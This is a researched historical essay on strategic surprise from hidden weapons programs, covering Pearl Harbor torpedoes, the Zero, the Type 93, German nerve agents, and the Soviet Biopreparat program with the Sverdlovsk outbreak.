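# Strategic surprise from rivals' hidden weapons and technology programs

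## What is strategic surprise, and how can a program be hidden?

Strategic surprise is a rival's act or capability that overturns the assumptions on which a state's security policy rests. Academic study of the subject dates from the Cold War, when fear of a nuclear attack without warning led American scholars to ask why governments so often fail to see attacks coming. Much of their work concerns the time and place of an attack. Another part concerns technological surprise, in which the shock comes from a rival's capability. The rival may have built the weapon or technology in secret, or more or less in the open while policymakers paid no attention. A hidden program is a weapons or technology effort whose existence, size, performance or progress a state conceals from its rivals.

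### Surprise and intelligence failure

The political scientist Richard Betts wrote one of the standard definitions of strategic surprise, which Arnold quotes in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*. The victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike." The "or" means that misjudging any one of these is enough. A government can expect a war, guess the month and the border correctly, and still misjudge how the enemy will fight because it has never heard of the weapon.

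Arnold applies the term to more than attacks. He counts an event as a strategic surprise if existing strategy made no allowance for it, if it then casts doubt on the premises of that strategy, and if it shifts the division of power between states. Strategy can fail to allow for an event even after a clear warning, if nobody acts on the warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define the technological kind similarly, as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions and requires a major response. They concede that including the response in the definition lets policymakers partly decide whether a surprise is strategic. That makes historical cases hard to count, since a government that makes no major response to a rival's new weapon has not, on this definition, suffered a strategic surprise.

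An intelligence failure is a mismatch between intelligence estimates and what later information reveals. It often accompanies strategic surprise, but either can occur without the other. In 2002 American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction, and US forces found none after the invasion. In February 2001 the director of the CIA publicly named al-Qaeda as the most immediate and serious threat to the country, yet the attacks that September caught the government unprepared.

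### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, supplied the terms that most later writers use. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could miss the Japanese attack of December 1941 when it was reading secret Japanese codes. She defined a signal as a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it (reprinted in SKMurphy, 2018). Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs, including those that point the wrong way. She found that Washington had plenty of relevant material and much more that was irrelevant. Different agencies held different pieces of evidence, ordinary bureaucracy slowed some pieces down, and security rules kept others from circulating.

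After a surprise, people forget the noise that surrounded the warning signals, so the signals look obvious in hindsight. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's observation that warnings that now seem unequivocal were ambiguous in December 1941 and occasionally inconsistent with an attack on Pearl Harbor.

According to Arnold's summary, Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, traced noise to three sources. The first is the enemy, which creates noise through denial and deception (keeping true information from a rival and feeding it false information) and through real indecision, because divided leaders send contradictory signals that are all correct. The second is the international environment, where either so much is happening that nobody attends to one danger or things are so quiet that nobody expects any. Analysts generate the rest themselves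 when they form a theory of the adversary and then interpret new evidence in light of it.

Wohlstetter built her account on an attack that Japan planned within a year. A weapons program usually takes longer and so ought to produce more signals, but she later worried about slow threats too. The Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (2005) describes her idea of a disaster that arrives through small changes, each seemingly innocent. Her example was Britain in the 1930s, which was reluctant to recognize that Nazi Germany was using arms control agreements to slow British rearmament while speeding up its own through ambiguous violations. She wrote that even hindsight is not very clear after each small change.

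Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, traced the failure to an earlier cause. He thought the American government of 1941 was thoroughly alert but expected the wrong thing. He saw the danger as "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant that planners keep rehearsing a few familiar dangers, whether or not those are the likely ones. He described their reasoning as circular. A contingency they have not thought about seriously looks strange, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to think about it seriously. For hidden programs this may be a worse problem than noise, because an analyst who has never considered that a rival might be building something has no category for the evidence, however much of it arrives.

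In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) concluded that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster decay. He put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who miss data. Remedies also tend to create new problems while they solve old ones. His notes describe two opposite mistakes, and a rule against either one encourages the other. Before the October 1973 war in the Middle East, officials disregarded warning indicators because these contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, decision makers fixed on the latest raw data and neglected the refined analysis.

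False alarms also do damage. Israel's command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, General Elazar, wrongly expected an attack in May. By October, when he was right, he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers.

Langan Riekhof and Lin are more hopeful. They agree that nobody can eliminate surprise, but they want governments to appoint a permanent devil's advocate who makes policymakers prepare for events that seem unlikely. Betts had already counted devil's advocacy among the remedies that are either impractical, because leaders have little time, or mixed blessings. The two views are closer than they sound, because a reform that cannot prevent failure might still make it rarer, though Langan Riekhof and Lin do not estimate how much rarer.

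### What a state can hide

In the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programs, the committee adopts a list of four types of technology surprise from a 2009 symposium report:

- a major breakthrough in science or engineering, which is rare (the example is the stealth aircraft that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began developing in the 1970s to defeat Soviet radar);
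- the revelation of a secret advance, where the technology may not be new but nobody expected the rival to have produced it (the Bombe, the machine that helped Britain break the German Enigma cipher, and whose existence Britain kept classified until the mid-1970s);
- faster progress than anyone anticipated (British radar in 1940);
- a new use for available equipment (the German Panzer divisions of the same year, which won through organization and tactics before Germany had its famous heavy tanks).

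The list sorts surprises by what startled the victim, and the types overlap. The stealth program, for example, was both a breakthrough and highly classified. The committee mostly reports that British radar had better range and accuracy than the German sets, which is more about quality than speed. To understand how a program stays hidden, it helps to ask instead whether the rival doesn't know about its existence, size, performance or progress.

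Britain kept the existence of the Bombe secret, but a state can also hide a weapons program inside a civilian one that everybody can see. Zarate and Sokolski summarize Wohlstetter's later study of India, which exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had built and the United States had supplied with heavy water, under agreements that allowed only peaceful purposes. Both suppliers knew all about the reactor, but India built the explosive in secret.

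A rival that knows of a program may still misjudge its size. According to the Washington Examiner piece, North Korea accumulated enough plutonium for several nuclear explosives despite the long negotiations of the 1990s. Other governments knew of the nuclear work, since they were negotiating over it, but the amount of plutonium, and so the number of possible bombs, was much harder to establish.

Performance is what a weapon or technology can do. Soviet intelligence might have learned that the United States was flying a new aircraft, photographed it and counted the airframes without learning what mattered, how faintly it appeared on radar.

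Progress is how near a program has come to a usable result, and the first Soviet atomic bomb is the standard example of misjudging it. American intelligence knew about the Soviet project but underestimated how close it was to a test. According to Arnold, the estimates that reached President Truman's defense secretary, Louis Johnson, and his national security aide, Sidney Souers, gave mid-1953 as the most likely time for a first test. The test came in August 1949. (Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, but on Arnold's dates it was a little under four.) Johnson and Souers at first refused to believe the evidence of the explosion, and Souers hoped that a Soviet reactor had had an accident.

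Intentions are easier to hide than capabilities, which require buildings, materials and people that leave traces. An intention may leave no trace, and its owner can change it overnight. Wohlstetter thought that analysts avoid bold assertions because the moves they have to predict are almost always reversible. Before the 1973 war, Israeli and American analysts judged correctly that Egypt and Syria could not retake their lost territory by force, but wrongly inferred that they would not attack. Arnold reports Henry Kissinger's later explanation that Egypt's President Sadat aimed instead to shake the belief that Israel was invincible.

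The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were also mainly a surprise about intentions. Washington knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles but did not expect it to dare to station them there. Arnold uses the episode to show that surprise comes in degrees. American intelligence found the missiles before they were operational. A later discovery would have been a bigger shock, and a public unveiling by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a much bigger one. The degree of surprise from a hidden weapons program likewise depends a great deal on how far the work has gone when the rival finds out.

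### Concealed or dismissed

A rival's program can surprise observers even if the rival did not hide it. Langan Riekhof and Lin list four conditions that contribute to surprise, only the first of which is the rival's doing: the rival practices denial and deception, observers assume the event cannot happen and dismiss the signs, leaders are busy with something else, or bureaucratic barriers keep pieces of the evidence apart.

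A program can be considered hidden if the surprised government could not have got the relevant fact right from evidence already in its own files or in public. If the evidence was sufficient but officials discounted or ignored it, the program was visible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shocked Washington with its R1 model in 2025, but Langan Riekhof and Lin count it as a visible case because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress and most AI researchers were not shocked.

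Concealment and dismissal can also work together, because an opponent who already thinks an idea absurd is easy to deceive. The Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023 shows this, although it was an operation rather than a weapons program and the full record is years away. According to accounts collected in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024), Israeli intelligence had a copy of the attack plan at least a year beforehand. Officials did not dispute reports that Hamas was training for it, but they judged that Hamas lacked the ability to carry it out. Hamas discussed the raid only through couriers and secure landlines, and on systems that Israel had compromised it spoke openly of a decision not to renew hostilities. Wirtz links the concealment and the dismissal through what he calls Handel's risk paradox: the riskier a plan is, the less the stronger side believes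 in it, and the less risky it therefore becomes.

Wohlstetter's point about hindsight applies to the test. Anyone who searches the files after a surprise will find something that pointed the right way, so a careless reader will conclude that nearly every program was visible. A fair reader weighs the evidence along with the noise that surrounded it at the time. It also matters who was surprised, since specialists may have known about a program for years before ministers read about it in the newspapers.

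There is also a bias in the other direction, because the known cases probably include too few of the programs that states hid best. Historians can study a hidden program only once it has come to light. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that the mere emergence of a technology is less likely to surprise anyone today, because innovation is so open. That is true of published work, but a well-hidden program leaves little in journals or patent files.

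### The AI terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Its developer trains it by running enormous quantities of data through specialized chips, which adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, so a project has a physical footprint even if its developer publishes nothing.

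All four kinds of concealment apply to AI. A government could hide that a project exists, how many chips it uses, how capable its best model is, or how soon the next one will be ready. A state's apparent lead is the advantage it believes it has, based on what it can see of its rivals. Analysts usually state this lead in months, as the time the follower needs to match what the leader can do now, because capability has no natural unit that they could count like missiles. That time is often short because developers release stronger models several times a year. An error of nearly four years, like the American one about the Soviet bomb, would be many times larger than a lead of a few months.

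## Which Japanese and German weapons did the Allies miss in the Second World War?

Historians usually treat Pearl Harbor as a failure to read Japan's intentions. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, an article on American assessments of Japan from 1918 to 1941, attributes the lack of a clear American intelligence forecast to Japanese leaders' secretive and opportunistic planning. But American planners were also wrong about Japanese weapons, and some of those mistakes made an attack look too difficult to be worth guarding against. In Europe, British and American intelligence missed an entire class of German chemical weapons until the last weeks of the war.

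### Torpedoes in shallow water

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it climbs to its running depth. Japanese aerial torpedoes plunged about 150 feet in the open sea, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum's *Thunderfish in the Sky* (2015). Pearl Harbor was only 40 to 45 feet deep, so an ordinary torpedo would have stuck in the mud.

Soon after British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto in November 1940, Admiral Harold Stark, the US Chief of Naval Operations, wrote that he was more concerned than before about the fleet in Pearl Harbor. But on February 15, 1941 his office told the Pacific Fleet that the harbor's shallow water limited the need for anti-torpedo nets. The letter, now the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), gave 75 feet as the minimum depth that "may be assumed necessary" for a successful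 drop. Taranto seemed to support this figure, since the British had launched their torpedoes there in 84 to 90 feet of water. Admiral Claude Bloch, the naval commander in Hawaii, replied in March that Pearl Harbor was 45 feet deep, and he advised against nets partly for this reason. According to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the congressional investigation, the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, agreed that nets should wait until the Navy had a lighter one.

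In June Stark's office partly withdrew the 75-foot figure. Its letter, *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), reported that American and British torpedoes had made excellent runs after initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, so no anchored warship could count on shallow water for safety. But it called an attack in 60 feet of water or more "much more likely". Pearl Harbor was shallower than that, so an admiral in Hawaii could still find the letter reassuring.

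There were other arguments against torpedo nets besides the depth of the water. The existing type was expensive and very heavy, and its moorings took up about 200 yards in a crowded harbor that ships had to be able to leave at short notice. A correct estimate of Japanese torpedoes might not have led to nets, but it would have made their inconvenience a weaker excuse for not installing them.

Japan didn't have the capability either when Stark's office wrote these letters. In mock attacks on ships in 1939, Japanese torpedoes had hit the seabed. In the summer of 1941, torpedoes still plunged about 66 feet even when pilots flew as low and slowly as they could, which the museum puts at twice the depth they needed. A pair of small gyroscope-controlled fins, with wooden covers that broke off on impact, solved the problem. They stopped the torpedo from rolling as it fell, so it entered the water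 upright and could use its rudders at once to pull its nose up. In test drops that began in September, torpedoes plunged about 40 feet, and by early November selected crews mostly kept them to 33. In a final trial by three crews, one torpedo still stuck in the mud. The carrier *Akagi* brought the last batch to the assembled fleet on November 24, two days before it sailed.

So the American estimate was roughly right about Japanese torpedoes in June and wrong by November. The new fins were secret, and so recent that American intelligence had little chance of hearing about them. The Navy still had reason to ask whether such a device was possible. In July 1940 British aircraft had made a torpedo attack on the French battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar, where the charted depth at the dropping point was only 42 feet. The February letter mentioned that the French now kept the *Richelieu* inside double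 nets and the water there was very shallow.

Admiral James Richardson, who commanded the fleet before Kimmel, had dismissed the torpedo threat in November 1940. He later wrote that he had wrongly assumed that if American torpedoes could not carry out such an attack, Japanese ones could not either. Historians call this mistake mirror imaging, or attributing one's own capabilities and methods to an adversary.

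### Six carriers

The torpedo planes also had to get within range of Hawaii. In April 1941 Japan put its main carriers under a single command, the First Air Fleet, and in November it sent all six of its large carriers across the North Pacific together. Americans knew that the ships existed, but Japan hid its plan to use them as one force and, once they had sailed, their position. The fleet kept radio silence, and American listeners, who tracked ships by their transmissions, lost track of the carriers. This had happened before when the carriers were in home waters, so the silence did not alarm them.

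American officers had expectations about how Japan would fight, but no report of a carrier fleet on its way to Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, a declassified CIA article by A. R. Northridge, who lived in China before the war, describes a military intelligence forecast from about the time of the attack. The forecast covered the possibility of great fleet battles in the Pacific and Japanese cruiser raids on merchant ships in the Gulf of Panama, but not of Japanese surface ships near Hawaii. Foreign observers had seen little in the war in China to correct these expectations, since the Japanese navy fought no fleet actions there.

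American commanders in Manila heard about Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft attacked them. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996), which draws on Wohlstetter, they reacted slowly partly because they thought Japan could not strike at once. They correctly presumed that all six large Japanese carriers were at Pearl Harbor, but they wrongly believed that Japan's new Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa (now Taiwan).

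### The Zero

The Japanese navy's October 1937 requirements for the Zero included twice the range of any other fighter of the time. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), an archival thesis on American assessments of Japanese air and naval power, explains that the designers achieved this by saving weight, because Japanese industry struggled to make powerful engines. They left out pilot armor and self-sealing fuel tanks. The resulting plane outclassed the US Navy's Wildcat in nearly every aspect of flight performance but was fragile when hit.

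The United States received accurate information about the Japanese Zero fighter in 1941. In January, the Japanese let an American assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit of a Zero at an exhibition in Tokyo. That spring, the Chinese shot one down over Chengdu and used the wreckage and prisoners' testimony to draw up a very accurate data sheet. According to Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'*, the American naval attaché in China sent the drawings to the Navy Department. Claire Chennault, who was training American volunteer pilots to fight for China, gave them to the War Department, which ignored them.

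The report from the attaché who had sat in the cockpit also met with doubt. Some readers accused him of underestimating the fighter's weight and overestimating its speed, and American engineers could not see why anyone would build so light an aircraft. The Americans also received plenty of what Wohlstetter called noise. In November 1940 a supposedly reliable source reported that the Zero had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the naval attaché took it for a copy of a Dutch design. A captured Japanese pilot said that the Zero was meant for diving attacks rather than long aerobatic fights, and the Americans concluded that it could not maneuver well.

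Many of these errors stemmed from a belief that the Japanese could imitate but not invent. Northridge recalls a popular story in which Japan built warships from stolen British plans that British intelligence had doctored, and the ships capsized at launch. Official reports were more careful about race than popular books, but they reflected the same idea that Japanese aircraft had to be copies. Pyke found that American observers were sure one new Japanese bomber was copied from a German aircraft but couldn't settle on which one. In 1940 an American attaché forwarded accurate test results for a captured B5N2, the type that later dropped the torpedoes at Pearl Harbor. Nobody who handled the report remarked that the design was entirely Japanese.

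Pyke nevertheless blames Japanese secrecy more than prejudice, and his comparison with the 1920s supports this view. In that decade, the Japanese Navy Ministry answered the American attaché's letters in full, and Americans toured Japanese factories freely. They thought little of Japanese airmen, yet their assessments were accurate. Their assessments of technology became badly wrong only after Japan closed itself off, especially once the war in China began in 1937. Americans were condescending in both periods, so condescension alone cannot explain the change.

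Secrecy better explains why Americans knew so little about new Japanese aircraft than what they did with the Chengdu data sheet. By 1941 they had the essential facts about the Zero. The most likely explanation is that secrecy kept good reports so rare that each one looked like an outlier, and readers fell back on what they already believed.

The error also did less harm than its fame suggests. In Pyke's account, American pilots learned the Zero's strengths and weaknesses from their first fights with it and changed their tactics. American analysts had correctly judged that Japanese industry could not sustain a long air war, and Japan built only 10,449 Zeros between March 1939 and August 1945. Pyke argues that this judgment mattered more than misjudging any one aircraft, because the United States planned for a war of attrition. Pyke is probably right about the outcome of the war, but the judgment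 did little to help the crews who met the Zero in the first months.

### The Type 93 torpedo

Japan's best naval weapon was the Type 93, a torpedo launched from surface ships that Americans later nicknamed the Long Lance. It burned its fuel with compressed oxygen instead of air, which gave it a much longer range and left almost no trail of bubbles. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox 2017), a US Navy history, gives its range as 12 nautical miles at 50 knots or 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, with a 1,080-pound warhead. The Aviation Museum gives nearly the same figures. American ships normally fired their torpedoes from within five nautical miles.

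The Japanese navy finished the torpedo in 1935. Torpedo crews were a highly trained and secretive elite, and the rest of a ship's company generally did not know that the "secondary air tank" held oxygen. Still, an American officer in Tokyo heard about it before the war. According to The Tides of History (2019), a history blog, the naval attaché Henri Smith-Hutton met an informant at a tennis club. The man's school was about to visit a Japanese destroyer, and Smith-Hutton taught him to estimate a torpedo's diameter by eye. He estimated perhaps 25 inches; Americans had assumed 21, and the true diameter was 24. He also said a Japanese torpedoman had boasted that the weapon used only oxygen. Smith-Hutton sent this to the Office of Naval Intelligence on April 22, 1940, and got no reply.

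According to Cox, naval intelligence vouched for the report's source and passed the information to the Bureau of Ordnance, which designed the Navy's own torpedoes. The Bureau dismissed it because it did not believe that Japan could have built a better torpedo than the American ones, and because it considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use. It had grounds for worrying about oxygen. The American and British navies had both experimented with oxygen torpedoes and essentially given them up because of the danger, and the Japanese had suffered several accidental explosions before they solved the problem. But the Bureau was wrong to treat its own failure as evidence of what a determined rival could do with more than ten years of testing.

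How much the Bureau could have learned is less certain. Cox implies that the informant described a torpedo with exceptional range, but in the more detailed account he reported only its diameter and that it used oxygen. An engineer could have inferred from those two facts that the range was long, though not the exact figure. That would have been enough for the Bureau to warn the fleet that Japanese torpedoes might travel much further than American ones.

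The Navy was also wrong about its own torpedoes. To save money, it had run no prewar tests of production torpedoes against real targets. The standard submarine torpedo ran about ten feet too deep and often failed to explode, and the Bureau at first blamed the captains who complained. The Office of Naval Intelligence did not reach its own conclusion about the Type 93 until April 20, 1943, nearly three years after Smith-Hutton's report. By Cox's count, the Type 93 sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers during the war, as well as the abandoned carrier *Hornet*, and killed more than 3,100 American sailors. Many of the ships' crews believed they were out of torpedo range.

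### Few people to watch Japan

The United States assigned few people to learn about Japanese weapons. Signals intelligence intercepts and decodes a rival's communications, but decoded messages are of little use if nobody has time to translate them. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) reports that American signals intelligence had only a handful of Japanese linguists before the war, and just one until 1937.

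More linguists would have helped the Americans learn more about Japan's plans than about its torpedoes, because the most important code they had broken carried diplomatic messages, which were unlikely to contain technical data. The main sources on weapons were the attachés in Tokyo, and Pyke shows how poorly the services had prepared them. The US Army never sent an air specialist, so infantry and artillery officers had to assess Japanese aircraft. The naval attachés lacked the training to spot subtle changes in technology, even though Japan was the main rival that the United States was planning to fight at sea.

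### German nerve agents

In late 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun while looking for new insecticides. Sarin, which is deadlier, followed in 1938. Both are nerve agents, far more lethal than the poison gases of the First World War. The German army took over the work and classified it. A plant at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, began producing tabun in 1942 and made about 12,000 tons, but sarin never reached large-scale production. Germany had hidden chemical weapons work before, testing the weapons at a secret site on the Volga with Soviet cooperation in the late 1920s and early 1930s, when the Versailles treaty barred it from having them.

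The Allies had at least one good chance to learn about the German nerve agent tabun earlier. In May 1943 British troops in Tunisia captured a German chemist who had worked on chemical weapons in Berlin, and he told his interrogators about the new agent. British specialists received a report of his statements, but it led to no action. The Allies identified tabun only in the spring of 1945, after they captured German shells with an unfamiliar filling.

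An archival study of British and American records attributes this to institutional arrogance. Both countries assumed they led in chemical weapons and so, the study argues, repeatedly failed to recognize important evidence. The cases of the Tunisian prisoner and the Type 93 both fit this explanation, because in each one specialists rejected a sound report of something they had not managed themselves.

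The same study, however, calls the nerve agents one of the best-kept secrets of the period. German secrecy and scarce sources can explain most of the Allies' ignorance more simply than arrogance can. Germany made tabun at one main plant, deep in its own territory, and never used it in battle, so the Allies had no casualties or unexploded shells to examine. A lone prisoner's story was hard to pick out from the many wartime rumors of secret weapons, most of which were false.

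But they do not excuse the lack of follow-up. A trained chemist had described a specific weapon, and British intelligence could have questioned other prisoners about it or looked for the factory. Assumed superiority is a good explanation for why the specialists let the matter drop. If they had pursued it, they might well have learned that a new agent existed, but probably not how much of it Germany had. Tabun was therefore mainly a concealed program rather than a dismissed one, whereas the United States had enough information by 1941 to assess the Zero correctly.

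Germany never used its nerve agents against Allied forces, so missing them did the Allies very little harm. Historians give several reasons for the restraint, including fear of retaliation with conventional chemical weapons and a German mistake about Allied capabilities. By postwar accounts, Otto Ambros, the IG Farben director in charge of production, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make tabun too, when in fact they had no nerve agents.

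## How did the Soviet Union hide Biopreparat?

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program behind Biopreparat, a company that made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat existed mainly to develop biological weapons, which spread disease-causing microbes or the toxins that some of them produce. The program operated in peacetime at dozens of sites and was far larger than Germany's wartime nerve agent program, which was hidden mostly at a single plant. The secret lasted from about 1973 until one of Biopreparat's institute directors defected in 1989. For the last ten of those years, American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty that banned such weapons, but it underestimated the program's size.

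### The treaty and the decision to cheat

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in the late 1920s. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use them against an aggressor. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Kremlin's civilian leaders considered his statement a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

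President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it allows research on vaccines and other defenses. Work done with the same staff and equipment can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, and the treaty created no inspectors to check.

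By the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders had already decided to expand their biological weapons program and base it on genetic engineering. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and attributes it to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling behind and probably concluded that promising weapons was the quickest way to get it funded. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological program, wanted to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it useless.

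Soviet officials also found it hard to believe that the United States had ended its biological weapons program. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubters that the Americans had moved their program into universities and private companies. If so, this was another case of mirror imaging, since the Soviet Union was about to do much the same.

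Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the Soviet germ warfare program that suggests American operatives spread false stories about a secret American one. If Soviet leaders believed these stories, American deception helped bring about a program that American intelligence then struggled to detect.

### How big was it?

The Politburo formed and funded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, according to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*. The Ministry of Defense had previously done the weapons work at its own sites, which kept operating alongside the new company. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at the ministry's sites. He puts the cost of Biopreparat's first 15 years at 1.5 billion rubles or more, which was a lot for biological research but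 modest compared with nuclear weapons.

Davis writes that civil work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. *Biopreparat*, a short profile by the Federation of American Scientists, describes about forty facilities whose staff were split roughly evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Part of the gap may come from how each source counts work on cures, which a weapons program also needs to protect its own people. But according to the profile, Biopreparat was also responsible for most Soviet biotechnological production by the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with such a small civil share at every site. The 15 percent figure looks more like an informed estimate than a measurement.

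### How the cover worked

Much of Biopreparat's cover story was true. In 1971 the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, started a real civil program in biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. The civil program gave the Soviet Union a partly correct official explanation for opening institutes and recruiting microbiologists. Biopreparat came under the agency for the microbiological industry, as an ordinary vaccine maker would.

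Civilian cover suits biological weapons because the work is dual-use: the same skills, buildings and machines serve both civil and military purposes. Like the reactor that supplied India's plutonium, Biopreparat's institutes could stand in full view, since satellite photographs of a building don't show the purpose of the research inside. Iraq also ran its biological program in an ostensibly civilian organization at first.

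If the first excuse failed and outsiders proved that a military laboratory was handling dangerous microbes, the Soviet Union could still say that it was developing defenses, which the treaty allows.

This kind of cover fools outsiders much more easily than employees, so the Soviet authorities also limited what each employee knew. Access to the program required a special "F" clearance, which very few officials and officers held in the early years. Zilinskas explains that the state classified biological weapons more highly than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, were legal. Most of the ministries and institutes that normally helped decide on new weapons had no say in this program. Biopreparat also split up the work, with some institutes doing advanced research and others developing the results. Some of Davis's 52 sites were only workshops or garages, and others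 were purely cover operations.

The Soviet Union also had to justify the program to the scientists inside it. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Those who believed the story could see the treaty violation as self-defense, which gave them a reason to keep quiet.

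The military kept the most sensitive decisions to itself. A new 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the program, under Smirnov until he retired in 1985. A general headed Biopreparat and had special access to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. This limited the damage a defector from Biopreparat could do, and it still limits what historians know.

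### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals that was mostly closed to foreigners. People normally catch anthrax from infected animals. Most of those who died lived or worked in a neighborhood just downwind of a military biological facility called Compound 19.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American reports. The first public account of the outbreak appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany with ties to Soviet émigrés. The CIA considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation and thought the evidence too weak to accuse the Soviet Union of storing illegal agents. Early in 1980 the newspaper gave more details, some of them wrong, including an explosion and about a thousand deaths.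 American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister. These were signals in Wohlstetter's sense, which the Americans had collected months earlier but had no reason to pick out until émigrés supplied a place and a date.

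By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, believed the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, but other stories circulated within the Soviet Union. An observer in the city reported in October 1980 that people still spoke of a gas explosion. Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief at the time, later recalled an official finding that blamed a dog.

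The meat story was a believable lie because anthrax was endemic in the region and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. American analysts also helped the story by wrongly assuming that inhaled spores killed quickly. People kept dying for nearly two months, so the analysts thought that some of the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He saw no sign of intestinal anthrax in it and began to doubt the sources, most of whom were passing on what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual.

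Meselson had another reason for caution. In the early 1980s the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", to its allies in Southeast Asia. Investigators, some of them associated with Meselson, later found this charge unsubstantiated. The same agencies backed both accusations, so an outside scientist could reasonably conclude that they were too quick to accuse Moscow.

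In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented the meat explanation and examples of autopsy data at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson, who had arranged the meetings, called the explanation "completely plausible". Two days after the first meeting, Einsel (1988) reported to the deputy director of Central Intelligence in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, and in May the CIA produced a critique of the Soviet story subtitled "The Deception Continues". Meselson set out his own view in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The same publication carried a call for both countries to open their biological defense laboratories to each other's scientists, who needed access more than a better argument.

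The evidence came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicated that people could fall ill weeks after breathing it in, so infected meat was not needed to explain the late deaths. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line. The analysts had been right about the source for 14 years, although part of their reasoning was wrong.

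The study did not settle the dispute over how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson thought it was a gram of spores or less, which could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought it was pounds, which would suggest production for weapons. A defector supported the American experts, saying that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

### What else did the West know before 1989?

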